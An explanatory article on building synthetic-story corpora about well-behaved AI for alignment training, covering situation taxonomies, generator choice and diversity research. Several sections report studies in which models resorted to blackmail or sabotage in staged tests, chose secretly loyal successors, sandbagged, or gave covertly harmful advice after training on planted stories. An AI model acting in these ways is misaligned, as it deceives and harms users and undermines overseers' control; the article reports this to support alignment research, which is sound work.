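# Generating Synthetic Stories About AI Systems That Act With Integrity

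## What the story corpora are and how they are made

Since 2025 several groups have used language models to write fiction about AI systems that behave well, and trained other models on it. A typical story puts an AI character under pressure, such as a chance to hide its own mistake or avoid a shutdown, and shows it acting honestly and accepting human oversight. The model that writes the stories is the generator, and a later model that trains on them is its successor. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has applied similar methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Outside the large companies, the main producers are Hyperstition AI, a small project that publishes its stories, and Geodesic Research, a group that trains models from scratch to measure how such text affects them.

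### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, without giving the model any explanation of what the text means. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next batch of text.

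The first and longest stage is pretraining, which produces a base model that can only continue a text. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a mystery novel cut off just before the detective names the murderer, where predicting the next word well requires following the plot. Knowing who is writing also helps. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article he wrote after the model's release. A base model has no settled character of its own and takes on whichever voice the text suggests.

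Midtraining follows, using a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. The last stage is assistant training, which many papers call post-training. Developers train the model on example conversations and then reward the answers they prefer, until the model converses, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests in a fairly consistent character. The result is an assistant model, the kind most people have used.

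Developers usually train models on stories through synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. They first train the model on machine-written documents that look like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant in them, and then give it chat training. Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with conversations as ways to teach a model Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should think and behave. They turned each document into a question and an answer, trained separate models on the two versions, and found that the models trained on documents recalled the constitution better. They attribute this to models getting most of their knowledge of the world from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model only that the assistant makes things up. They also consider fiction useful because a narrator can describe a character's reasons and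 state of mind as well as its actions.

### Why stories about AI might matter

Pretraining text includes much writing about AI, from research on deceptive systems to novels in which the computer turns against its crew. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model learns from this writing how AI systems are likely to act, and acts that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. If so, stories about well-behaved AI would make good conduct more likely. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model predicts for an AI character.

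Some researchers doubt that assistant training erases what a model learned about AI from novels. Most of them hold some version of the persona view, which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) set out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*: pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and assistant training builds the assistant out of those characters, with whatever values they carry. On this view, the old expectations can resurface in situations that assistant training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with the Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, and which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they worked alone with software tools. In one such test, which let the model sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. That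 fits the idea of a trained character laid over a less reliable general expectation about AI, though it doesn't show that the expectation came from fiction.

Training experiments have had mixed results. In tests by Tice and colleagues, base models chose the option classed as misaligned in 45% of scenarios when trained without added documents about well-behaved AI, and in 9% when trained with them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports no clear benefit from part of the same data in more realistic tests.

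Both of those studies used many kinds of documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used only stories, none of which contain AI. It trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI assistant model, on 6,000 short scenes in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted halfway through and from then on gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The retrained model did the same in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless scenes gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In another experiment, the adviser helps competently with spreadsheets while the narration describes posture and gestures that hint at dislike of the work. A model trained on these scenes became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

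The same researchers found that the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit more often. In a story corpus, then, the kind of character who behaves well may matter as much as the good behaviour. However, the study shows only that planted faults, quirks and preferences can carry over into finished assistants, not that a base model can acquire integrity from fiction.

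### Why machines write the stories

The first reason to generate the stories with AI is the volume needed. Tice and colleagues wanted synthetic documents to make up about 1% of all training text, which meant 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The novels that Hyperstition AI generated average about 169,000 tokens, so it would take more than 32,000 of them to supply that much text. Human authors have not written that much fiction in which the AI behaves well. This reason is weaker for smaller corpora. Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, which a hundred novelists could write in a year.

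They would still be slow and expensive, and they would have to start again each time the builder changed the brief. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of a dataset is one of the most important parts of their work, which is practical only if each new version costs little. Several of the generators that Tice and colleagues chose are small, cheap models. Aaron Silverbook of Hyperstition AI doubted that his second corpus would work, but made it anyway because it was "relatively cheap".

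The third reason is control over content, which may be the strongest reason for research. Tice and colleagues could generate one set of documents in which the AI acts well and another in which it acts badly in the same situation. *Story Imprinting* generated the dialogue before the narration, which made it possible to change only the gestures and keep every spoken line. Anthropic's prompts forbid dates, links and named experts, because a model trained on invented facts may later repeat them confidently.

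Aaron Silverbook found that models writing fiction lose track of open plot threads and fail to stop at the right point, so long stories become monotonous. He therefore gave the generator existing plots to follow, mostly from older books or a collection of plot summaries.

### One story from start to finish

An imagined story about a harbour can show the whole process.

1. The builder chooses a situation. An AI discovers that its own mistake has got somebody else into trouble, and nobody but the AI can see the record that proves it.
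2. The builder chooses a generator. A base model will continue a document that opens like a collection of such stories, while an assistant model will follow instructions.
3. A small program picks seeds, which are pieces of content that make one prompt differ from the next. This prompt gets a fishing port in winter, an AI that keeps the register of berths, and the form of a story told in letters.
4. The generator writes a draft of some 2,000 words. The AI has promised one berth to two boats, the boats have collided, and the harbourmaster has blamed a young clerk; the AI could alter the register, but writes to the harbourmaster and explains what it did.
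5. A second model, or a fresh copy of the first, rewrites the draft with the constitution in front of it. In the draft the AI owned up only after an insurer began asking questions, so the rewrite moves the letter to the night before.
6. A judge model, which is a model prompted to score or reject text, screens the new version for mixed messages. It should reject the story if, for instance, the AI had cleared the clerk by reading her private mail and the narrator admired it for doing so.
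7. Another program searches the corpus for near-duplicates, stories that differ in wording but repeat most of the text or plot. It finds the same events in a railway signal box, with trains in place of boats, and the builder keeps only one of the two.
8. The story joins the training text. The successor learns to predict it token by token like anything else, and after assistant training the builder tests whether the successor's conduct has changed.

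Few projects treat all of these as separate steps. For each document, Tice and colleagues wrote a single prompt that gave the generator a situation, the action the AI took, the action it declined, some themes and a form such as "news article". *Story Imprinting* used two prompts for each story. Anthropic's general document pipeline has five layers, in which Claude lists about a hundred types of document, splits them into several thousand subtypes, drafts the documents, rewrites them and scores them against the constitution. Planning variety from the top down, as the first two layers do, is called fan-out. Anthropic made its first stories much more simply, by showing a base model the constitution, a title and a target length and letting it continue.

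### The main corpora

| Corpus | Date | Maker | Generator | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 2025 | Hyperstition AI | Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT for about 2,000 plot outlines; no model named for the prose | About 5,000 novels; 881 million tokens in the copy used by Tice and colleagues | Retellings of known plots with a helpful AI companion added |
| Short stories | Early 2026 | Hyperstition AI | None named | About 40,000 stories of some 10,000 words each | Tales of a benevolent, angel-like being in many periods and places |
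| Scenario documents | February 2026 | Tice and colleagues (Geodesic Research) | Six models, among them GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two Olmo models | 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens | Research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages, film summaries |
| First story set | May 2026 | Anthropic | A base model | 14 million tokens | Stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by the constitution |
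| Later story set | May 2026 | Anthropic | None named; Claude writes the company's other documents | About 12,000 stories, 30 million tokens | Stories of an AI that handles difficult conversations with composure, with its inner life narrated |

The dates for Anthropic are those of publication, and the company must have made at least some of this material earlier.

The sizes are not directly comparable. The 11 billion tokens of Tice and colleagues include two collections of nearly equal size, one where the AI takes the aligned action and one where it takes the misaligned action, because they needed both for comparison. Fiction is only one of the forms in each collection. The documents average about 740 tokens, just over a page, and much of that text explains why the AI chose as it did. An earlier version of the study, which Geodesic Research posted in December 2025, described only about 559,000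 documents.

One Hyperstition novel retells *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI as a companion on someone else's journey, and most of its text is about the river, the other characters and the plot. Tice and colleagues suspect that this dilution is one reason both Hyperstition corpora helped their models less than the scenario documents did. They had 28,872 of the short stories, about 346 million tokens. The hero of these stories, unusually, isn't an AI. Their makers left a placeholder for its name so that researchers could insert a symbol the model had never seen, train on the stories, and then tell the model that it was one of these beings.

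Anthropic's two sets are far smaller than the others. The company used the later set, which has 12,000 stories, only together with documents about Claude and its constitution. The largest corpora in that line of experiments exceeded 300 million tokens.

Some synthetic training text serves the same purpose as the stories but has no plot. Anthropic has proposed "model spec midtraining", in which a model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss its developer's behavioural rules and the reasons for them before it is trained on any examples of the rules in use. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into 51.4 million ordinary pretraining documents, about a tenth of the total. The comments average 53 tokens and are written in the voice of the future assistant, responding to the preceding text in light of a constitution. They add only 2.7 billion tokens to a run of 500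 billion, but they expose the model to its intended character from the start of pretraining, alongside every kind of text.

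## Choosing the situations the stories cover

The builder picked the single situation for the harbour story. A corpus needs thousands of situations, and a generator left to invent them will probably repeat a few familiar ones, so most builders list situations before generating any stories. Anthropic's first stories were an exception, since their prompt specified no situation.

Gaps in the list matter because a model may fall back on its old expectations about AI in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues believe the Claude 4 models did this when they resorted to blackmail. As part of the fix, the researchers took existing training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and varied the instructions that open the conversation. Models trained on the altered mix improved somewhat faster on honeypots, which are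 staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

Builders have started their lists from three places: a set of test questions, a constitution, and a catalogue of document types.

### Starting from a test

Tice and colleagues wrote the test questions first. They collected 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, along with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop. They gave each text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to write short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action had to be tempting rather than obviously villainous. This produced 2,671 questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own values. For each question, other models then wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which the AI takes the aligned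 action.

Every document in such a corpus has a definite dilemma and a known right answer. Claude's scenarios were also more diverse when it had a source text to work from. But the texts reflect the worries of people who write about AI risk, so the most frequent topics in the list of scenarios are deception, loss of control, power-seeking and self-preservation. An everyday dilemma, such as whether to tell a novelist that her book is dull, is unlikely to come up.

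A mistake in a question also carries over to every document generated from it, so one wrong label will make some 2,800 documents teach the wrong lesson. In one borderline case, an AI has information that would help another AI solve a safety problem, but can pass it on only through a channel it has no clear permission to use. Claude labelled sharing the information as the aligned choice. GPT-5.2, instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, chose to stay within its authority, and many builders would agree with it. GPT-5.2 disagreed with fewer than 1% of the labels, so such cases were rare, but someone should still read the questions before generating documents from them.

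The researchers also had Claude write 1,503 questions from the ten chapters of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. They generated no documents for these, so they could check whether training on the article questions carried over to other questions.

### Starting from a constitution

A list of situations can instead start from the conduct the builder wants. Kutasov and colleagues did this for a set of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and the same steps would work for stories. They divided the constitution into sections short enough for separate prompts. They showed Claude the constitution and a summary of the failure that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for the relevant principles. For each principle, Claude proposed several types of prompt, then wrote a scenario of each type to test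 the principle.

In one of the resulting chats, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much automatic defences should be allowed to do without human approval, now that attackers move faster than the staff. Claude discusses the considerations but leaves the decision to the people who run the grid.

This starting point lets the builder see at once if a principle has no scenarios. Deciding how finely to divide each principle is harder. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of enlarging a document of five rules before generating training text about it. One version split each rule into many subrules to cover more cases, and the other, of the same length, explained the reasons behind each rule. Both reduced misconduct in tests unlike the training data, but the explanations reduced one fault more, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to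 justify a harmful action. In one model the rate of this fault was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. The training text contained no stories, but the result suggests that a builder need not cover every case if the stories give the AI's reasons.

### Starting from types of document

In Anthropic's five-layer fan-out, Kutasov and colleagues start from the kinds of text that appear on the internet. In the first two layers, Claude plans the variety by listing types such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then dividing each into tens of subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. In the third layer, Claude drafts several documents for one subtype in a single session, so it can see what it has already written and is more likely to try something different. The last two layers are rewriting and scoring.

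A fresh copy of Claude has no context from the earlier layers, so Anthropic often begins the prompt at every layer with the same preamble stating the overall goal. The preamble establishes that every document should belong to a world in which Anthropic has published a constitution for its models. Without it, a copy given only the words "podcast transcript" might divide podcasts into cookery, football and true crime.

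The preamble also contains rules for the whole corpus, including the ban on invented facts. Anything the documents quote from a real AI model has to agree with the constitution. The tone should vary between documents, and some should criticise the constitution. In the preamble, Anthropic also invites documents that look off topic, such as stories about well-behaved AI.

This design varies the form of the documents, but not necessarily the situations they cover. The drafting prompt contains a subtype and the whole constitution, so Claude chooses which part of the constitution to write about. Even with a thousand subtypes, every document could be about honesty and none about privacy. For a story corpus, the builder can keep the layers but have Claude list principles in the first and situations in the second.

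### The dimensions of a situation

To find the gaps in any of these lists, a builder needs a taxonomy that describes each situation along several dimensions. Six dimensions are enough to distinguish most situations in the existing corpora.

| Dimension | Possible values | In the harbour story |
|---|---|---|
| Principle at stake | Honesty about mistakes, respect for privacy, acceptance of correction | Honesty about its own mistake |
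| Deployment | Chat adviser, company email agent, monitor of another AI | Keeper of the register of berths |
| Source of pressure | Threat of replacement, an ambitious goal, a persuasive user | An easy chance to hide the mistake |
| Stakes | Anything from an awkward moment to loss of life | Two damaged boats and a clerk's job |
| Who is watching | A supervisor, somebody who checks later, nobody, a suspected tester | Nobody |
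| Cost of acting well | None, a missed target, the AI's own replacement | The harbourmaster's trust |

Builders can easily forget to vary who, if anyone, is watching. If a human supervisor appears in every story, a model could learn that AI systems behave well under supervision but learn nothing about how they behave without it. One of Tice and colleagues' questions concerns an AI that is fairly sure it is in a staged test, where the aligned choice is to act exactly as it would anywhere else.

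Sacrifice matters because good conduct that requires none can have more than one explanation. If an AI character tells the truth and earns praise every time, the stories fit a character that values praise as well as one that values honesty. Li and colleagues demonstrated this kind of ambiguity by training two copies of a model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes by a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

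*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) measured how models' behavior changes as good conduct becomes more expensive. The models dispatched trading ships, and could either follow a charter of rules or hire the cheapest crew. One model trained on documents about the charter, and then on examples in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. When the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time, even as the charter's crew became more expensive. The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples with ones that put profit above the charter. The rate fell to 13%, and the model followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

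A builder who tests only situations where an AI loses nothing by acting with integrity would not notice that weakness, and one who writes stories only about such situations gives the model no example of an AI that accepts a loss to act with integrity. Claude gives up nothing by offering good advice in the power-grid chat, but in the company email test that Li and colleagues used, an AI that declines to leak data or endanger an employee has to accept its own replacement.

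### Counting the cells

Combining the dimensions gives a grid. Suppose a builder lists 10 principles, 12 deployments, 6 pressures and 5 levels of stakes, and leaves out the other two dimensions for now. The grid has 10 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 3,600 cells, each a different kind of situation. A corpus of 12,000 stories, the size of Anthropic's later set, would average about 3.3 stories per cell, and the builder would use seeds to vary the stories within each cell.

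That average would be the same even if a third of the cells were empty. If a program picks a cell at random for each story, the chance that it never picks a given cell is (1 − 1/3,600)^12,000, or about 3.6%, so about 128 cells end up with no story. A generator that chooses its own situations will pick some more often than others, which leaves many more cells empty. If 80% of the stories fall at random into 20% of the cells, those 720 cells hold about 13 stories each and the other 2,880 average 0.83, which leaves about 1,250 cells with no story.

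The builder should therefore check the lowest counts as well as the mean. Having a program work through the cells in order is safer still. Three stories per cell take up 10,800, leaving 1,200 for the situations that matter most. Some combinations make no sense, such as a loss of life that depends on a birthday poem. The builder should remove these first, because a generator will write something for them anyway.

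A much smaller corpus can still cover every pair of values, so that each principle appears at least once in each deployment, each deployment at least once with each pressure, and so on. Deployments and principles have the most values, and their pairs alone need 12 × 10 = 120 stories. A careful arrangement fits all the other pairs into the same 120. Such a corpus might include a story about honesty under threat of replacement and another about honesty in a coding job, but none that combines all three. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 12 × 10 × 6 = 720 stories.

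These smaller targets become more useful as the taxonomy grows. Adding three values for who is watching and two for cost expands the grid to 21,600 cells, more than 12,000 stories can fill. Covering every pair of values still takes at least 120 stories, and covering every combination of three still takes at least 720.

The count should come from the finished stories, because a generator told to write about privacy may produce a story about honesty instead. A judge model can label each story on every dimension if the builder has defined the labels clearly enough to distinguish them. Tice and colleagues note that many of their own topics overlap. For example, sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, is also a form of deception.

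Counting the stories in each cell of the grid won't reveal a category that nobody listed. If the list of deployments leaves out AIs that supervise other AIs, the grid has no cell for them. To find such omissions, the builder needs an outside source, such as a textbook's table of contents or a record of failures in real models. Anthropic, for instance, learned of the blackmail problem from an assessment of Claude 4 during its training.

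The closest evidence on the effect of leaving a cell empty also comes from Baines and colleagues. Their charter had seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered all of them, but the later training examples demonstrated only five, which the models learned completely. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed anyone following those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models. The rules were invented for a fictional shipping trade, and a model may need fewer examples of something like honesty, which appears throughout pretraining data. Even so, a builder who cares about a principle should include stories in which characters act on it, rather than rely on stories that only mention it.

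### Writing close to the tests or away from them

Builders also have to decide how closely the stories' situations should resemble the ones they will use to test the model. Close resemblance seems to raise scores. Tice and colleagues think it may be the main reason their scenario documents outperformed both Hyperstition corpora. The second of those corpora did worse than the scenario documents even though it drew on a list of constitutional principles and a wide mix of places, periods and conflicts. The researchers also suggest that models as small as theirs may be unable to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes choices.

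A test is useful only if it represents the many situations nobody has tested. When the builder writes documents for the test questions, the score rises, but this may show only that the model has learned what to do in those particular situations.

Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios with the same structure as their honeypots and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant declined to misbehave. Misconduct on the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, but this kind of training did not reduce misconduct in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The researchers consider the approach risky because it removes little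 of the misconduct and makes the rest harder to detect.

In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, so they look quite unlike the honeypots. Three million tokens of advice chats still improved honeypot scores as much as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and the resulting model also did better in the audit.

Tice and colleagues partly guarded against memorisation by including textbook questions that none of the documents were based on. Misaligned choices on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had done more than memorise particular answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the textbook and the article questions, in the same two-choice format and about similar risks. OpenAI reused about 230,000 of the aligned documents and found a clear effect on the article questions, a smaller effect on the textbook questions, and no overall effect when the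 model carried out tasks as an agent. In chat tests, models trained on either the aligned or the misaligned documents did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making the subject of alignment more prominent. If so, the choice of situations could matter more than what the AI does in them.

Anthropic didn't write either of its story sets around blackmail or the other honeypot scenarios used as tests, and many stories in the later set show ordinary difficult conversations with users. Adding the later set to the documents about the constitution still reduced misconduct in the tests. This is better evidence of a general change in character than the same improvement from stories about blackmail would be. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' emphasis on composure was necessary, or whether any stories about a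 kind and ethical AI would have worked as well. It is also unclear why fiction unlike the tests helped Anthropic's models more than it helped those of Tice and colleagues, since the models, stories and accompanying documents all differed.

A builder can write high-stakes stories and still have a meaningful test by deciding in advance what to leave out. It is better to hold back a whole value of some dimension, such as one deployment, than a random sample of situations, because a random sample will closely resemble situations in the training text. Holding back 2 of the 12 deployments leaves 3,000 cells for the 12,000 stories, or four stories per cell, and 600 cells for test scenarios in deployments that the stories never use. If the builder keeps revising the corpus to improve the score on those test scenarios, the corpus gradually becomes tailored to them, so the builder should leave some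 of them unused until the final model is ready.

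## Choosing the model that writes: base models and assistants

Anthropic used a base model to write its first stories and uses Claude, an assistant, to write most of its other documents. The two kinds of model need different prompts and tend to fail in different ways.

### How to prompt each kind

A base model only continues text, so its prompt has to be the beginning of a document in which the desired story would naturally come next. A plain instruction may not work. Given "Write a story about an honest AI in a harbour", a base model might continue with another writing exercise, because the instruction looks like an item from a list of exercises.

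Kutasov and colleagues published the prompt behind Anthropic's first stories. It begins with the full text of the constitution, which it calls the "model spec". It then says that Anthropic trained Claude to understand this document deeply and asked Claude for fictional stories about superintelligent AI, one of which follows. It also tells the reader to note how the AI in the story "inhabits and embodies the model spec". The prompt ends with a title, and the base model continues from there.

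This account is invented, since Claude didn't write the stories, but it makes a suitable story a likely continuation. The words "superintelligent AI" alone could easily lead a base model into a plot about a murderous computer. The constitution and the remark to the reader make such a plot less likely. Only the title and the stated length change between stories, so all the variety comes from those and from chance.

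A builder can tell an assistant what to write. Anthropic's drafting prompt for its general documents contains the subtype, the constitution, a request for realism and an instruction to put the result between two tags so that a program can extract it. It also lists seven names that Claude must never use, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, presumably because they kept turning up. For the harbour story, a builder could ask for the double-booked berth, the blamed clerk and a story told in letters, and expect a draft with all three.

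### Why assistants write such similar stories

The list of banned names addresses only part of a wider problem, which seems to arise in the two steps of assistant training. Developers first train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for producing the kind of answer people chose when comparing pairs (preference training).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the sameness to those comparisons. Annotators systematically favour familiar text. The researchers call this typicality bias and link it to established findings in psychology. A model trained on such choices is rewarded for ordinary writing as well as good writing.

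We can calculate the strength of this effect for the usual form of preference training, in which developers reward the model for a high score and penalise it, with a weight β, for moving away from the model it started as. If the starting model gave a story probability *p*, and the story's score is *r*, the trained model's probability for it is proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/β). Suppose the annotators' taste for the familiar adds α log *p* to every score. Among stories of equal quality, the final probability is then proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 + α/β.

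Suppose a starting model gives one of seven equally good plots a probability of 40% and the other six 10% each. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the most likely plot rises to 73% and each of the others falls to about 4.5%. This can happen even if the annotators didn't dislike the rarer plots.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the diversity of a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which diversity survived supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a different study, which found that much of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning. The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may explain the conflict. In them, supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's diversity toward that of the target data,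 so the result depended on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning on example answers that all sound alike would therefore make a model's output less diverse, though more varied examples might not.

### Comparisons of base models and assistants

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four assistants built from it. In one test, the model played hide and seek against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities and always searched its most likely hiding place. The large base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, compared with 53.1% for a version with only supervised fine-tuning and 33.2% for a version that had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. A builder who wants an assistant with more varied output could therefore look for a developer that publishes the version with only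 supervised fine-tuning.

In their other test, which is closer to fiction, the large base model and two of the assistants wrote four-line poems on everyday topics such as coffee and sleep. For each of four topics, five poems from each model competed in three contests, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Paid annotators judged the contests by making 720 comparisons between pairs of poems. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, never won for pleasantness, and won one of the four preference contests. Its poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. Annotators' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), roughly as one would expect if preference training rewards agreeable writing. Twelve contests over sixty short poems are limited evidence about whole stories, though.

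In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared stories from eight base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with stories from the official assistant version of each. Every story began "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight features, including the location, the genre and the main character's name. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of these labels, which is zero when every story gets the same label and rises as the stories spread more evenly over many labels.

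Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally produced less varied ones, so the gap between base models and assistants grew with size. Asking an assistant for several different stories in one session, as Anthropic does when drafting documents, increased variety, but not to the base models' level. Springer and colleagues also found that the more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning data, the less varied its output became. They designed a training method that recovered about 85% of the lost variety in stories for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Few builders could use it, however, because it requires annotated documents during pretraining.

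These comparisons use models released in 2024. Today's assistants follow instructions much better, but the problem seems to remain. According to *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), commercial assistants can imitate human narratives but still write stories that resemble one another more than human stories do.

### What goes wrong with base models

Incoherent stories can also raise entropy. A story that wanders from a fishing port to a desert, for example, adds to the variety of locations. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic. West and Potts had to keep sampling until they had twenty poems of the right length per topic, and they used only the large models for the contests because the small ones were much worse at the task.

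The longer the story, the more chances a base model has to make a mistake. It may contradict itself about who caused the collision in the harbour, or finish the story and go on to write readers' comments. It also hasn't been trained to avoid sexual content, cruelty or claims about real people, any of which may appear without warning. Base models also often predict that AI characters will misbehave, as Tice and colleagues found, so even with the constitution in the prompt, some stories will probably return to the familiar plot in which the AI deceives its makers for their own good.

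A builder who uses a base model should expect to throw away many drafts. If one draft in five is usable, a corpus of 12,000 stories takes 60,000 drafts, and the screening has to reject the other 48,000.

### What goes wrong with assistants

Assistants produce fewer unusable drafts, but their stories can lack force. A story about integrity needs someone or something that makes dishonesty attractive. In the harbour story, an owner might argue, with some justification, that an honest report will ruin three families. A model trained to be harmless and agreeable may give him weak arguments or have him apologise after one polite refusal, so readers don't feel the temptation that the AI resists.

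The assistants won the poetry contests for pleasantness, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't test it. Assistants can write about misconduct when told to. Tice and colleagues used six generators to produce millions of documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action. It helps to put the antagonist's best argument in the prompt instead of leaving the assistant to think of one.

Assistants may also give too little weight to plot. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to choose 20 of 200 constraints for planning a story. The list was split equally among style, events, characters and setting. The models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events. When asked for creativity, they chose 19% fewer constraints on events and 29% fewer on characters than under a basic instruction, and more on setting. These were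 choices from a list, not finished stories. Still, a character shows integrity through what it does, so a builder should specify the decision and its consequences, and not just ask for a creative story.

### Letting a base model draft and an assistant refine

Some builders may want both the range of a base model and the control of an assistant. *BARE*, short for Base-Refine (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), combines them in two steps. Given three examples, a base model writes another item of the same kind. An assistant then improves that item, with instructions to keep its basic idea.

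The researchers measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. School maths problems written by the large Llama 3.1 assistant had an average similarity of 0.421, against 0.313 for those from its base model. The base model was also more varied on emails and newsgroup posts, but less varied on programming questions, because it copied phrases from the examples in the prompt. Refinement barely changed the similarity scores for maths and programming. In every category, though, it made the generated items harder for GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, to identify when it had to pick the poorest item from a group in which all the others were real.

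They then trained a small assistant on 1,000 maths problems from each source and tested it on 500 others.

| Who drafted the training problems | Who refined them | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 21.8% |
| Llama assistant | Nobody | 17.8% |
| Llama base model | Nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama assistant | Llama assistant | 25.4% |
| Llama base model | Llama assistant | 29.8% |
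| Llama assistant | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama base model | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Drafting with the base model raised the score with both refiners, by 4.4 and 5.0 percentage points, though with only 500 test problems, chance could explain much of either difference. Adding a refinement step helped more. With the same assistant writing the drafts, it raised the score from 17.8% to 25.4%, or to 30.8% when GPT-4o did the refining. A builder without access to a base model can therefore get much of the benefit by having an assistant revise its own drafts.

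Zhu and colleagues worked with emails, maths and code, where a refiner can correct an answer without changing the idea. The two are harder to separate in fiction. If the refiner rewrites a harbourmaster's oddly voiced letters in its own style, it removes part of what the base model contributed. Correcting the AI's conduct may also require changing the plot, since the conduct is part of it. A builder should measure variety before and after refinement, because the results for maths problems may not carry over.

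### How the generator changes the trained model

Two models can follow the same prompt and still produce training text with different effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, using documents meant to make a model more compassionate towards animals. They filled a single template with random choices of institution, subject and type of document, such as a policy memo or a research abstract. They had three small commercial models each write 1,000 documents from it, then trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.

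The trained models then answered 26 questions about situations such as moving a colony of foxes out of a city park. The model trained on documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7%, against 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's documents and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. The untrained base model scored about 10%, so all three sets helped, but Gemini's raised the score by eight or nine points more than the others.

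That result comes from only one trained model per generator, so another run could have given a different gap. The grading may also have favored the model trained on Gemini's documents, because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that judge models favor models related to them by training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini did best because its developers trained it for a broad range of tasks rather than for speed or mathematics, but they did not test this.

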